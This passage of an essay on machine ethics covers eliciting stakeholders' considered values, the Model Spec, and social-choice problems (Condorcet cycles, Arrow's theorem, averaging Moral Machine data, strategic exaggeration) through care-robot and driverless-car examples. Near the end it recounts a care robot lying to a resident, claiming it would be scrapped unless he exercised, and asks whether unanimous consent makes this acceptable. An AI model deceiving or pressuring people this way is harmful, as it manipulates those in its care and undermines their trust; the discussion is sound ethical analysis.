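Assuming this could wrong her just as easily. Many people genuinely don't care about knocking, and people who adjust to a disability often have good reasons for valuing the lives they lead. Elster suggested looking at what happens when the options change, because a preference that comes from experience tends to last, while an adapted one follows whatever is available. The home could have the robot knock for a month and then ask her again. This is better than guessing, but it only works for options that someone has thought of and the builder can afford to provide.

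### Who decides when someone has reflected enough?

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani and colleagues say a system should follow "legitimate" changes in people's moral views and ignore those caused by tiredness or bias. Somebody has to decide which changes are legitimate, and somebody has to make the same decision about every correction to a stated answer.

Suppose the resident says that nobody should hear about her missed painkillers, and her daughter replies that her mother hasn't thought about it properly. Adequate reflection might mean reading a leaflet, talking to a nurse, or spending a week without the pills, and someone has to choose which standard applies. If the stakeholders choose it, they do so with the views they already have, so their unreflective views determine the robot's values. They could reflect on the standard first, but then someone would have to decide how much of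 that reflection is enough. If the designers choose the standard, they can no longer say that the system's values came only from the people they asked.

Some standards, though, are uncontroversial. If the resident thinks that her painkiller is a sleeping pill, correcting her imposes no one's values. *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* observes that people readily reject judgements that they know come from bad information, faulty deductions or personal interest. But it adds that this standard is undemanding and often leaves many contradictory judgements in place. Differing factual mistakes do not explain why the participants disagreed about whether dependants should count.

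Correcting errors is also less neutral in practice than in principle, because a builder has to choose which facts to mention. In the kidney interviews, information about life expectancy on dialysis was relevant and led some participants to ignore the first few years of waiting. An interviewer could also have told them that obesity makes surgery riskier, or that it often goes with poverty. Participants regarded the surgical risk as a reason to count obesity and the link with poverty as a reason for caution about counting it. No interviewer can mention every relevant fact, and any selection will influence the answers.

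Rawls's conditions exclude anyone who must weigh one of their own interests, which suits elicitation even less well because stakeholders are mostly people whose interests the machine will affect. Applied strictly, this condition would rule out the care-home resident's judgements about her own medicine and waiting-list patients' judgements about kidney allocation. Yet Rawls also wants judges to understand the interests at stake, ideally from experience, and these people understand them best. A builder can reasonably relax one requirement to satisfy the other, but this is a moral choice about whom to trust.

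Defenders of reflective equilibrium mostly refuse to fix such standards beforehand. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they think people should settle what counts as justified or consistent while reflecting. A builder could follow this advice by asking people afterward whether they still accept the way they reflected. A method that people reject after trying it is clearly a poor one, but several methods might pass. One resident could consult a priest and another a doctor. Both could be convinced they had chosen the right person and still reach opposite conclusions about the same treatment.

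The reply justifies correcting plain mistakes in stakeholders' answers before encoding them, and a builder who skips this step is careless. But builders still need a standard for judging answers that contain no plain mistakes, and stakeholders cannot supply that standard without already relying on one.

### Asking for reasons

Knowing the reason for an answer can help a builder extend it to a case nobody asked about. In the interviews, most participants wanted to count time on the waiting list. Some thought it showed how urgently a patient needed the kidney, others thought it showed how long the patient had suffered, and others thought it was only fair to respect the queue. These people might make the same choice in nearly every survey question, but they would disagree about a patient who has just joined the list and has a year to live. One participant, who described the decision as triage,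 said this patient should come before someone who had waited ten years and needed the kidney less.

Keswani and colleagues suggest adding short interviews to surveys, because relying on interviews alone costs too much. The interviews would probably have revealed the yes-or-no rule about dependants, and adding them is the cheapest improvement for most builders. But people's explanations can still be wrong, as the repeated kidney survey showed. An interviewer who presses for reasons may also favour people who are good at giving them over, for example, a resident who has thought for years about wanting to be left alone but finds it hard to explain why.

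### Deliberating in groups

Keswani and colleagues also recommend citizens' assemblies, in which selected members of the public discuss a policy and try to agree on it. Participants can raise facts and objections that someone thinking alone would miss. For example, a nurse can explain what a missed dose of insulin does, and a resident can describe what it is like to have a machine report on her.

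Discussion can also make people more extreme without making them better informed. In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie brought together small groups from two Colorado cities, mostly liberal Boulder and mostly conservative Colorado Springs, to discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. Afterwards, the people from Boulder gave more liberal answers in private than they had before, and those from Colorado Springs gave more conservative ones.

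Organisers can reduce this effect by mixing people with different views, providing balanced briefings and using trained moderators. The Colorado groups had none of these, so their results don't show that well-run assemblies fail, though they do show that the outcome depends on how organisers compose the groups. Even a fair organiser sets a standard for adequate reflection when deciding what makes a briefing balanced.

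### Asking for values instead of choices

Many of the problems with the kidney choices arose when a builder tried to infer values from them. A builder could instead ask people what they value. Six values recur in the interviews: helping those who will benefit most, helping the most urgent cases, helping patients on whom others depend, favouring those who will look after the kidney, giving less priority to those who behaved irresponsibly, and avoiding unfairness. Most participants held several of these values.

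The smart home example showed that people can accept every value in a list and still be horrified by what the list implies. The list of kidney values also leaves out how to trade one value against another, which participants could not put into numbers. Some participants used fairness as a limit on what the other values could justify, while others gave it a weight or used it to break ties. An encoding has to specify how fairness is used, because the word alone leaves that open.

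Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman try to elicit priorities as well in *What Are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?* (2024). A language model interviews people about what they would pay attention to when responding to a difficult request, such as a question from a girl considering an abortion. Participants then look at pairs of values and say whether someone who moved from one to the other would have become wiser. In a trial with 500 Americans, 89.1 per cent felt that the process represented them well. This is encouraging evidence that people can discuss values without just repeating political slogans. However, participants' own unexamined views of wisdom and good reflection determine which values rank highest.

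### Working out what people would want

The most ambitious remedy is to compute the considered judgement directly. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligent AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wished to be. The AI would act only where those extrapolated wishes agree. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving him box B would go against his decision but follow his volition, which is to have the diamond.

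Yudkowsky anticipated the question of who sets the standard. He wanted people's wishes to be "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated", so that humanity's own views would guide the method. But the AI's designers must first decide whether to consult people's present wishes about the method or their improved wishes. Present wishes may be unreflective, and finding the improved ones already requires a method of extrapolation.

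Philosophers had raised other difficulties for Brandt's and Railton's accounts. In *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988), David Velleman argued that there is no single way to present the facts vividly. A doctor can explain the risks of an operation with a percentage, a photograph or the story of one patient. All three may be accurate yet produce different desires. Brandt's procedure therefore has no definite result until someone chooses the presentation. The dispute between Awad and colleagues and Bigman and Gray over "equal treatment" and "indiscriminate killing" is a small example of the same problem.

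David Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) questions whether anyone could have all the information. To compare two lives fairly, the adviser must know what living each one is like. But what some lives are like depends on not having known others. An adviser who has lived in luxury cannot know how a simple life feels to someone who has never experienced anything else. The adviser could experience one life, forget it, experience the next, and recover all the memories at the end, but Sobel doubts that an adviser who had done this would be a trustworthy judge. Such an adviser might even see the actual person's limited life as most people would see life after a severe brain injury, and conclude that it wasn't worth continuing.

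In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), Connie Rosati asked why a person should listen to a fully informed version of herself. Taking in so much information would change someone's character, and the changed person may have concerns that the original person neither shares nor respects. If the resident learned what every possible life was like, she might become someone who finds painkillers and privacy equally trivial. It isn't obvious that this person's opinion should override that of the woman who lives in the care home.

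These objections are serious for a theory that defines a person's good by what they would want with full information, but they are much weaker against small corrections. The resident can learn that drowsiness wears off in a week without experiencing every possible life, and she would still recognise herself afterwards. Staff can usually make small corrections by telling her the facts and letting her decide, so no machine has to predict her answer. As the imagined changes get larger, the objections become stronger and prediction becomes more necessary, because the improved person isn't available to ask.

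Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson, in *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (2013), considered whether extrapolation could avoid Sobel's problem by using many advisers instead of one. Each adviser would know only some of the person's possible lives, and they would vote or bargain over what the actual person should do. This removes the need to fit incompatible experiences into one mind, but the advisers may disagree, so the designers need a rule for combining their views.

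### What "ordinarily" leaves open

Developers of general-purpose AI models already have to decide how far their models should look past the instructions people give. In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models should understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement when instructions don't cover a situation. The Spec treats instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value. The word "ordinarily" allows for exceptions but doesn't specify how a model should recognise one or what it should rely on instead.

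*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages that give part of the answer. OpenAI doesn't want models to follow instructions only literally, but it also warns against a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that they may regret it, but it should not treat its prediction of their later view as "a decision the user has already made". The model thus has the role of Railton's adviser, but it may only advise the user.

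Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that models may also use earlier conversations and stored memories as evidence of what people intend. This can help when an instruction is ambiguous, but past requests have the same limits as other evidence from behaviour. A resident who has never asked a robot to knock may not care about privacy, or may never have thought it was possible to ask.

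Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's Spec have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. OpenAI has asked the public where they disagree with the balance it has struck (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*), but the company still writes the Spec.

Suppose a care robot running on such a model looks after a resident who is lucid in the mornings and often confused at night. One night she tells the robot not to report a missed dose. If the medicine is a painkiller, the robot can wait and ask her again in the morning. If it is insulin, waiting may be dangerous, and the robot has to act either on what she said or on a prediction of what she would say in the morning.

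## Choosing whose judgements count and combining them when they conflict

The resident's evening and morning wishes may conflict, but both are hers. A care robot also has to deal with the wishes of her daughter, the nurses and the home's manager. Even if a builder knew what each of them thought on reflection, the robot could not follow all of their judgements when they conflicted.

*Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Seth Baum, 2020) uses "social choice ethics" for the view that a machine should act on the combined ethical views of society. A builder who accepts this view must choose whose views to count (standing), how to find out what those people think (measurement), and what rule to use to turn their judgements into one (aggregation). Measurement covers everything from the wording of a survey to Brandt's and Railton's idealised reflection.

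Some builders favour social choice because people should have a say in decisions that affect them. Others favour it because they would rather not make ethical decisions themselves. Baum finds some merit in the first reason but none in the second, because the builder has to make all three choices before consulting anyone.

### Who votes on who votes

Before people can vote on whose judgements count, someone must choose who votes. Baum points out that women in the United States and elsewhere first got the vote when men voted to give it to them.

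Driverless cars raise the same problem. Driving faster saves the occupants time but uses more energy and causes more pollution for everyone else. In one study that Baum cites, energy use per mile varied by 13 per cent depending on how engineers programmed the car. If the car learns its driving style from its occupants, only they have standing, and it will probably drive faster than other people would like.

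Suppose 100 people live along a road and 20 of them own driverless cars. The builder wants a vote on whether the owners alone or all the residents should set the cars' speed. If only the owners vote, they may well keep the decision for themselves, but if all 100 residents vote, the other 80 can outvote them. Another ballot can't settle which group should vote, because someone would have to choose the voters for that ballot too.

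The builder could start by asking everyone the machine affects. This seems fairer than asking only customers, but it rests on a moral principle that the builder adopted without a vote. It is also partly circular, because whether the cars affect a family half a mile away depends on how fast they drive, which the vote is supposed to decide.

It is harder to decide whether children's judgements should count. About a quarter of the world's people are under 15, and elections exclude them on the ground that they can't yet make reasoned judgements. Baum thinks excluding children may not matter much when their parents have standing, since parents usually look after their children's interests. It matters more when young people hold different views from older people, as they do about gay and transgender people, and the machine is a chatbot or a robot that polices behaviour in public. A care home has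 a similar problem with residents who have dementia, because excluding everyone who reasons poorly would exclude many of the people its robot affects most.

Future people can't answer a survey. The present generation could speak for them, but it tends to value the future less than the present, by an amount that depends on how this is measured. Baum cites a review of 41 studies whose estimates ranged from valuing future gains slightly more than present ones to not valuing them at all. A builder could appoint people to vote on behalf of future generations, but would have to decide how many votes those generations get. Future people may vastly outnumber the living, so giving them one vote each would let their representatives outvote everyone alive today. If they get no votes, their interests depend on the goodwill of people who may gain by ignoring them.

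Baum accepts that consulting people can help designers impose less of their own views. A designer who lets everyone on the road vote on speed imposes less than one who sets it alone. But the choice of voters can still decide the result. The care robot's rule about reporting every missed pill won approval from everyone consulted only because the builders hadn't asked the resident.

### A majority that goes round in a circle

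Suppose the builder counts the judgements of the resident, a nurse and the resident's daughter. When the resident misses a pill, the robot can log it, remind her again or report it to a care worker. The resident wants to be left alone. The nurse wants the robot to remind the resident again and, failing that, to report the missed pill. The daughter wants the robot to report it, but thinks another reminder would upset her mother more than saying nothing.

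| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident | Log | Remind | Report |
| Nurse | Remind | Report | Log |
| Daughter | Report | Log | Remind |

The resident and the daughter prefer logging to reminding. The resident and the nurse prefer reminding to reporting. The nurse and the daughter prefer reporting to logging. This is a Condorcet cycle, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. Whichever option the robot chooses, two of the three people would prefer the same alternative.

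Holding the votes one after another doesn't help, because whoever sets the order can choose the winner. If the group first votes between logging and reminding, logging wins and then loses to reporting. If it starts with reminding and reporting, reminding wins and then loses to logging. If it starts with reporting and logging, reporting wins and then loses to reminding.

Cycles may be fairly rare. If three people ranked three options at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings, or about 6 per cent, would produce a cycle. Cycles can't arise if everyone places the options on the same scale, such as from least to most intrusive, and likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. The daughter breaks this pattern by preferring both extremes to the middle. Her view is still reasonable, so a builder who promises correct behaviour in every case has to decide what the robot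 does when a cycle occurs.

One solution is to ask how strongly people feel. If the daughter strongly prefers reporting and the others have only mild preferences, reporting seems the best choice. Yudkowsky hoped that his extrapolation of humanity's wishes could let a strong preference held by 10 per cent of people outweigh a weak one held by 60 per cent. But the builder then has to compare the strength of different people's feelings, and the resident's "nine out of ten" may not mean the same as the nurse's.

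Some people also hold values that they refuse to trade off against anything else. In Baum's example, one person thinks nobody may pollute excessively, and another thinks nobody may restrict how people drive. The machine can't choose between these views if it treats both as infinitely strong, and if it caps their strength, it misrepresents what both people believe.

### Voting on the reasons or on the verdict

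Majorities can also contradict themselves on yes-or-no questions. Suppose everyone in the home agrees that the robot should call a doctor if and only if a resident is in danger and unable to decide for herself. A resident refuses her insulin, and the nurse, the daughter and the manager give their opinions.

| | Is she in danger? | Is she unable to decide? | Should the robot call a doctor? |
|---|---|---|---|
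| Nurse | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Daughter | Yes | No | No |
| Manager | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each person has applied the rule correctly. But different majorities think that the resident is in danger, that she can't decide, and that the robot shouldn't call a doctor. Philosophers call this a discursive dilemma.

If the robot follows the majority on each condition and then applies the rule, it will call a doctor. It can give a coherent reason for doing so, although two of the three people think the call is wrong. If it follows the majority on the verdict, it won't call, but it can't justify this using the rule everyone accepts and the majority's view of each condition.

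Deciding by conditions also gives people a reason to misreport what they think. The daughter doesn't want a doctor called. If she says that her mother isn't in danger, the majority on that condition changes and the robot stays silent.

A top-down builder, who asks whether the conditions hold, will probably produce a robot that calls, while a bottom-up builder, who asks for the verdict, will probably produce one that doesn't. The robots differ even though both builders consulted the same three people, none of whom was confused or inconsistent.

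In 2002 Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that this problem extends beyond majority voting. No rule can accept every combination of consistent opinions, treat all people alike, treat all the connected questions alike, and always produce a complete and consistent set of answers. A builder can avoid the problem by treating some questions as more basic than others, as deciding by conditions does.

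### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow had proved a similar result for rankings in 1951. Suppose at least two people rank three or more options, and a rule turns their rankings into a single ranking for the group. It seems reasonable to want the rule to meet five conditions:

- *Any opinions.* The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- *A proper ranking.* The group's ranking covers every pair of options and never goes round in a circle.
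- *Unanimity.* If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- *Independence.* The group's order for two options depends only on how people order those two, and not on where they put anything else.
- *No dictator.* There is no person whose preferences always become the group's, whatever everyone else wants.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions. Voting on one pair of options at a time can fail to produce a proper ranking, as in the missed pill example. The Borda count, another common rule, gives points for each place in a person's ranking, but it does not meet the independence condition.

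Suppose three stakeholders rank logging first, reporting second and reminding last, while two others rank reporting first, reminding second and logging last. With three options, a first place earns two points and a second place earns one. Logging gets 6 points, reporting gets 7 and reminding gets 2, so the robot reports. Then an engineer discovers that the robot has no speaker and removes reminding from the list. With two options, a first place earns one point, so logging wins 3 to 2. The engineer changed the result without voting, even though no stakeholder had changed their mind or put reminding first.

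Arrow's theorem is compatible with fair group decisions, though people sometimes read it as ruling them out. A rule that breaks one of the conditions in some cases may work well in most others. Majority voting meets all the conditions when there are only two options, and it also works when everyone's opinions fit along one scale. The theorem covers only rules that use rankings alone, so a builder who is willing to compare the strength of different people's feelings can avoid it by using comparable scores. A builder can also reject a condition such as independence, which prevents the rule from using the rest of a person's ranking as a clue to how much they care.

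The theorem means that a builder who combines rankings has to decide which condition to give up. It has nothing to do with whether an option is morally right.

### Averaging 1.3 million people

*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) uses the Moral Machine's data to build a four-step system that decides what a car does when a crash is unavoidable and the law doesn't settle the choice.

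1. *Collect choices.* The researchers used 18,254,285 choices between pairs of outcomes, made by 1,303,778 visitors. That is about 14 choices each.
2. *Learn each person's priorities.* They described each outcome x by 23 numbers, such as how many victims are elderly men and whether the victims are passengers. For each visitor, the program finds a list of 23 weights, called a preference vector β, that best explains that visitor's choices. An outcome's score is the weighted total β·x. The model puts the probability that the visitor prefers x to z at Φ(β·(x − z)), where Φ is a function that gives 50 per cent when the scores are equal and approaches 100 per cent as x pulls ahead.
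3. *Combine the people.* The program averages all the vectors into one.
4. *Decide.* In a crash, the car scores each available outcome with the average vector and picks the highest.

Averaging in advance matters because a car has only a fraction of a second to act and can't consult a million models in that time. Averaging also rules out cycles, since it gives every outcome a single number by which it can be ranked. The system avoids Arrow's theorem by using the sizes of people's weights as well as their rankings.

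Noothigattu and colleagues also proved that the choice of voting rule hardly matters in the last step. Any rule that treats voters alike, treats options alike and never penalises an option for gaining support, such as the Borda count, will have the top-scoring outcome among its winners. But the proof applies to an imaginary electorate generated from the average vector. The researchers had already decided how to combine the real voters in the third step, when they chose to use an average. They suggest that keeping several typical models instead of one might be more accurate.

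Their average also gives more influence to people who answer consistently, because people who answer erratically get smaller weights, as in the kidney studies. A builder might think this is right, since firm views may deserve more influence, but it doesn't count everyone equally.

To test the third step, the researchers ran 3,000 dilemmas and compared the average model's choices with those of a Borda count over the separate models. The choices matched 98.2 per cent of the time when there were two possible outcomes and 95.1 per cent of the time when there were ten. This is good evidence that averaging loses little compared with the Borda count. The test doesn't measure whether the choices were right or whether the separate models represented the visitors well.

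The models trained on Moral Machine data may not have captured each voter's preferences accurately, because visitors gave only about 14 answers each and the model had to learn 23 weights. In a simulation with ten features and 20 voters, the models picked the group's true favourite 84.3 per cent of the time when trained on 30 answers from each voter, and 92.4 per cent of the time with 100 answers each. Noothigattu and colleagues report that later work improved the predictions by letting the models learn from one another's data.

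The method looks more promising on a small scale. Some of the same researchers applied it with 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, to decide which organisations should receive donated food. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees, who were familiar with the decisions they were voting on, unlike most visitors to a website about crashes. Many answered up to 100 questions, and the models predicted about 90 per cent of their choices.

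### What a minority gets

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examine how averaging treats a minority. They imagine a population with two groups. Everyone in a group has the same preference vector, and the two groups' vectors have the same length and differ only in direction. The share of randomly chosen pairs of outcomes on which the groups disagree equals the angle between their vectors divided by 180 degrees.

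If the minority makes up a share α of the population, the average points in the direction of

(1 − α) × (majority's vector) + α × (minority's vector).

The minority wins a disputed case when the average vector sides with it. Feffer and colleagues show that this happens in a share of disputed cases equal to

(angle between average and majority) ÷ (angle between minority and majority).

If the majority's vector points east and a 30 per cent minority's points north, the two are 90 degrees apart and the average is 0.7 east and 0.3 north. The angle between the average and the majority's vector is arctan(0.3 ÷ 0.7), or 23.2 degrees. The average therefore gives the minority's answer in 23.2 ÷ 90, or about 26 per cent, of the disputed cases.

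At 150 degrees, the minority's vector points partly backwards, 0.87 west and 0.5 north. The average is 0.7 − 0.3 × 0.87 = 0.44 east and 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 north, which is only 18.8 degrees from the majority's vector. The minority therefore moves the result 18.8 ÷ 150, or about 12.5 per cent, of the way from the majority's direction to its own.

| Angle between the groups | Cases in dispute | Disputed cases a 30% minority wins |
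|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | about 30% |
| 90° | 50% | about 26% |
| 150° | 83% | about 12.5% |

A minority that mostly agrees with the majority wins nearly its proportional share of their disputes. As the groups disagree more often, the minority wins a smaller share.

Whether averaging is unfair to the minority depends on the alternative. It is more generous than a simple vote on each dilemma, which the minority would lose every time. Under averaging, a minority with a 30 per cent share wins the cases that matter most to it, those where the gap between its scores for the two outcomes is more than 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.3, times the majority's gap. A proportional share of the decisions is not always the right target either. A group that wanted cars to sacrifice homeless people first would have no moral claim to decide the outcome of 30 per cent of crashes.

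Real populations don't divide into two uniform groups. Feffer and colleagues say the problem persists when people within a group differ, but they didn't estimate how any actual minority among the Moral Machine's visitors would fare.

### Giving false answers

People who know that a program will average their answers may exaggerate. Suppose the majority cares only about saving more lives and the minority cares only about protecting people who obey the law. If everyone answers honestly, the average gives a weight of 0.7 to saving lives and 0.3 to obeying the law.

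The majority can cancel the minority's influence by pretending to favour lawbreakers. If its members report a weight of 0.90 on lives and −0.43 on obeying the law, the average becomes

lives: 0.7 × 0.90 = 0.63,
obeying the law: 0.7 × (−0.43) + 0.3 × 1 ≈ 0.

The car now ignores the law, and the majority wins every dispute. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority can win every dispute whatever the minority reports. So if the two sides reach an equilibrium, where neither could gain by changing its answers, the majority wins every disputed case.

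An equilibrium exists when the angle between the groups' true vectors is less than 180° − arcsin(α ÷ (1 − α)). For a 30 per cent minority (α = 0.3), the limit is about 154.6 degrees, so equilibria exist at both 90 and 150 degrees. In these equilibria, the minority's 26 and 12.5 per cent both fall to zero. Beyond the limit, one side can always do better by changing its answers again.

Strategic exaggeration requires people to know the size and views of the other group, and to report their weights directly. Millions of strangers judging 13 crash scenes each are unlikely to meet these conditions, but a care home's committee or two organised lobby groups might. Feffer and colleagues argue that members of a group wouldn't have to coordinate, because each would have the same reason to exaggerate.

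Cruder manipulation has already happened. Baum describes how Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from the Twitter users who talked to it, and a vocal minority soon taught it obscenities. Users were not limited to one vote each, so the most persistent had the most influence.

Other rules give people less reason to lie. Under random dictatorship, the program picks one person at random and follows that person's preferences. Nobody gains by lying, because your answer only matters if the program picks you, and then the honest answer is best. A 30 per cent minority also has a 30 per cent chance of getting its way. But the rule ignores everyone else, and critics say it leaves too much to chance. The minority gets everything or nothing if the builder draws once for a whole fleet of cars, and two identical crashes may end differently if the builder draws again for every crash.

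A builder could also take the median, or middle value, of people's answers for each weight. One person can't gain by exaggerating, because raising an answer that is already above the median doesn't change the median. A group acting together can still gain this way. The median is also worse for minorities than the average is. If 70 people give a weight of 0 and 30 people give a weight of 1, the median is 0. In Feffer and colleagues' two-group population, the majority wins every disputed case under this rule, even when everyone is honest.

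### Letting norms argue

Averages and votes ignore people's reasons. *Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2019) proposes a system that uses those reasons. The system represents each stakeholder by a set of norms, which are rules about what to do and why. It builds arguments from the norms and works out which arguments can be accepted together.

In one example, a smart home detects a teenager smoking marijuana in a place where this is illegal. It can take no action, tell the parents, or tell both the parents and the police. The stakeholders are the family, the manufacturer and the law.

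- The parents argue that the house should tell them about bad behaviour and then leave the police out of it.
- The manufacturer argues that the house should serve its customers and not report them unless the law requires it.
- The law's argument is that the behaviour is illegal, so the police should know.
- The teenager argues that smoking for a medical purpose doesn't count as illegal.

The house has observed that the smoking is recreational, which defeats the teenager's argument. Two positions remain, the law's and the one shared by the parents and the manufacturer. The house chooses between them by comparing the values behind each. It ranks legality first, followed by responsibility, privacy, autonomy, the customer's good and health. One method favours the side whose values can match or outrank every value on the other side. Legality outranks every other value, so the law's side wins and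 the house calls the police. Another method compares each side's lowest-ranked value. This is health for both sides, so they tie.

The three stakeholders would have voted two to one against telling the police. Liao and colleagues reject majority rule, and their method has an advantage over it. If the smoking were medical, the teenager's argument would defeat the law's, and the house would tell only the parents. The house would not have to ask the stakeholders again, and it could explain what had changed.

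The result still depends heavily on the ranking of values. If privacy came first, the house would not involve the police even when the smoking was recreational. Liao and colleagues take the ranking as given. They expect certification authorities to supply one eventually, and suggest that users could set it in systems that can't do much damage. They list how to choose the ranking as a challenge for future work. When stakeholders disagree about it, the builder has to combine their opinions on that too.

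*The Jiminy Advisor* (Liao, Pardo and colleagues, 2023) describes a later version with three ways to resolve a dilemma. The system first checks whether the stakeholders' existing arguments settle it. If not, it pools their norms, so that one argument can draw on the expertise of several stakeholders. If that fails, it uses its own rules about which stakeholder has priority in which context. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) notes that a machine may have to decide in real time, when it can't ask the stakeholders for their views.

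The system has no conflict to resolve when the stakeholders' norms agree. If a smart hospital detects smoke and every stakeholder's norms recommend sounding the alarm, it sounds the alarm. In harder cases, the system may rate two actions as equally justified, or it may reach the final step, where it follows a ranking of people that somebody had to write. The stakeholders also have to foresee the kinds of situation that their norms cover.

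### Going against a unanimous verdict

Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, describe a reasonable-looking method for combining ethical theories that violates unanimity, seemingly the safest of Arrow's conditions. The method gives each theory a weight that represents the share of people who support it. They argue that these weights should depend on the situation, because surveys about simplified dilemmas leave out things that matter. A robot with little time to calculate, for example, should put less trust in a theory that relies on predicting consequences. They also let the weights differ between the actions the robot is considering.

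Suppose a firefighting robot in a hospital can save only one of two rooms. The left room contains scarce insulin that many patients may need, and the right room an unconscious patient. The robot consults two theories. Under act utilitarianism, it would judge each action by its consequences, while under two-level utilitarianism it would normally follow rules and calculate consequences only when the rules don't fit.

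| | Weight for left room | Score for left room | Weight for right room | Score for right room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 0.6 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 0.4 | 4 | 0.87 | 3 |
| Weighted total | | 2.2 | | 2.61 |

The left room scores one point higher than the right room under both theories, but the robot goes to the right room. If it had used the left room's weights for both rooms, the right room would have scored only 1.2.

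Szabo and Modgil compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern found within the parts of a data set reverses when the parts are combined. In 1973, women applying to the University of California, Berkeley, had higher admission rates than men in four of the six largest departments but a lower rate overall, largely because more of them applied to departments that rejected most applicants. Szabo and Modgil conclude that violating unanimity isn't necessarily a fault, and that the paradox shows the limits of methods that ignore context.

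They make a good case for paying attention to context, but this reversal is hard to defend. The right room ranks higher because most of its weight goes to two-level utilitarianism, which gives high scores to both rooms. A reason to distrust one theory's score for the right room isn't a reason to think the room is better. A builder could instead adjust the weights once for the whole situation and use the same weights for every action. The robot would still respond to context, and it would always follow a unanimous verdict.

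### Does social choice avoid moral choices?

In a 2024 position paper, Conitzer and colleagues argued that social choice theory, the study of rules for group decisions, should guide developers when people give AI systems conflicting feedback. The practical case for this is strong, because anyone who trains a model on many people's ratings is already combining their opinions, often without thinking of it as a vote, and it is better to use a rule with known properties. The properties that Conitzer and colleagues recommend include resistance to strategic answers, independence of clones (adding a near-copy of an option shouldn't change the result) and anonymity (it shouldn't matter who gave which answer).

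In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Kevin Baum and Slavkovik (2025) reply that combining people's opinions moves moral commitments elsewhere, often where they are harder to see, rather than avoiding them. Builders still decide whose opinions count, how to represent them and which rule to use to combine them, and each decision needs a moral justification.

Their main example is a program that decides whether to remove a post containing "Napalm Girl", the photograph of a naked child fleeing an attack in the Vietnam War. Removing the post counts as good for protecting children and bad for preserving history. Keeping it counts as bad for protecting children, but good for preserving history and for public access. Even if the stakeholders agree on all of these judgements, the outcome depends on a rule for combining them, which nobody asked the stakeholders about. If the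 program allows only options that are good in at least two respects, it must keep the post. If it rules out any option that is bad in even one respect, it may neither keep the post nor remove it.

Baum and Slavkovik's view is mostly compatible with that of Conitzer and colleagues, although they present it as opposed. A developer can use social choice theory without believing that it is morally neutral. A care home can use the theory to learn which properties a rule has and which properties no rule can combine, but not to decide which property to sacrifice. Baum and Slavkovik want developers to make the assumptions behind the method explicit and open to challenge, not to stop consulting people. A list of a rule's known properties helps with this. Their argument counts much more against a developer who claims that a vote has removed the need for moral judgement than against Conitzer and colleagues.

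The two sides do disagree about anonymity. Baum and Slavkovik think it sometimes matters whose judgement it is. For example, a group choosing lunch might reasonably give more say to the person whose birthday it is. Baum and Slavkovik also draw on a condition Amartya Sen called liberalism, under which some matters are for particular individuals to decide. Someone who objects to nudity should be able to make their own phone block it, whatever most people think.

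They seem right about this, at least for care robots. Whether anyone is told about a missed painkiller is arguably the resident's own business, in which case she shouldn't have just one vote in three. If the decision is hers, the Condorcet cycle disappears and the robot logs the missed pill. But the argument is weaker for insulin, where her life may be at risk, and weaker still if she is confused. Somebody has to decide which matters are her own business. Sen also proved in 1970 that giving even two people the final say over one matter each can conflict with the rule that unanimous preferences must be followed.

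A builder can at least find out how much these choices matter by running the same answers through several rules and several lists of voters. If the robot does the same thing every time, the choice of rule doesn't matter in that case. If it doesn't, the builder should show the stakeholders the different results before asking for their approval. They may then disagree about which rule to use, and the builder will need another rule to settle that.

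## Whether stakeholder agreement makes behaviour right

Suppose a care home has overcome all of these difficulties. Everyone the robot affects has had a say, knows the relevant facts, has thought carefully and gives the same answer every time. They also agree with one another, so they don't need a voting rule. HERA's care robot lied to get Mr Smith to exercise, telling him that it would otherwise go to the junkyard. Everyone affected, including Mr Smith, agrees that the robot may lie to residents when a lie will get them to exercise.

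A robot that tells these lies is correctly implementing a faithful encoding, but it behaves rightly only if lying to residents on these terms is morally acceptable. Some people would say the agreement makes it acceptable, because the residents knew what they were accepting. Others would say a machine shouldn't trick old people for their own good, even if all of them voted for it.

### From "is" to "ought"

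Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, argue that facts about what people value cannot by themselves establish what a machine ought to do. They point out that "values" can mean what people happen to prefer or ethical principles that someone can defend. Surveys discover values in the first sense. A builder who treats the results as values in the second sense has derived an "ought" from an "is", as in this argument:

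> Everyone affected agrees that the robot may lie to get residents to exercise.
> Therefore, the robot may lie to get residents to exercise.

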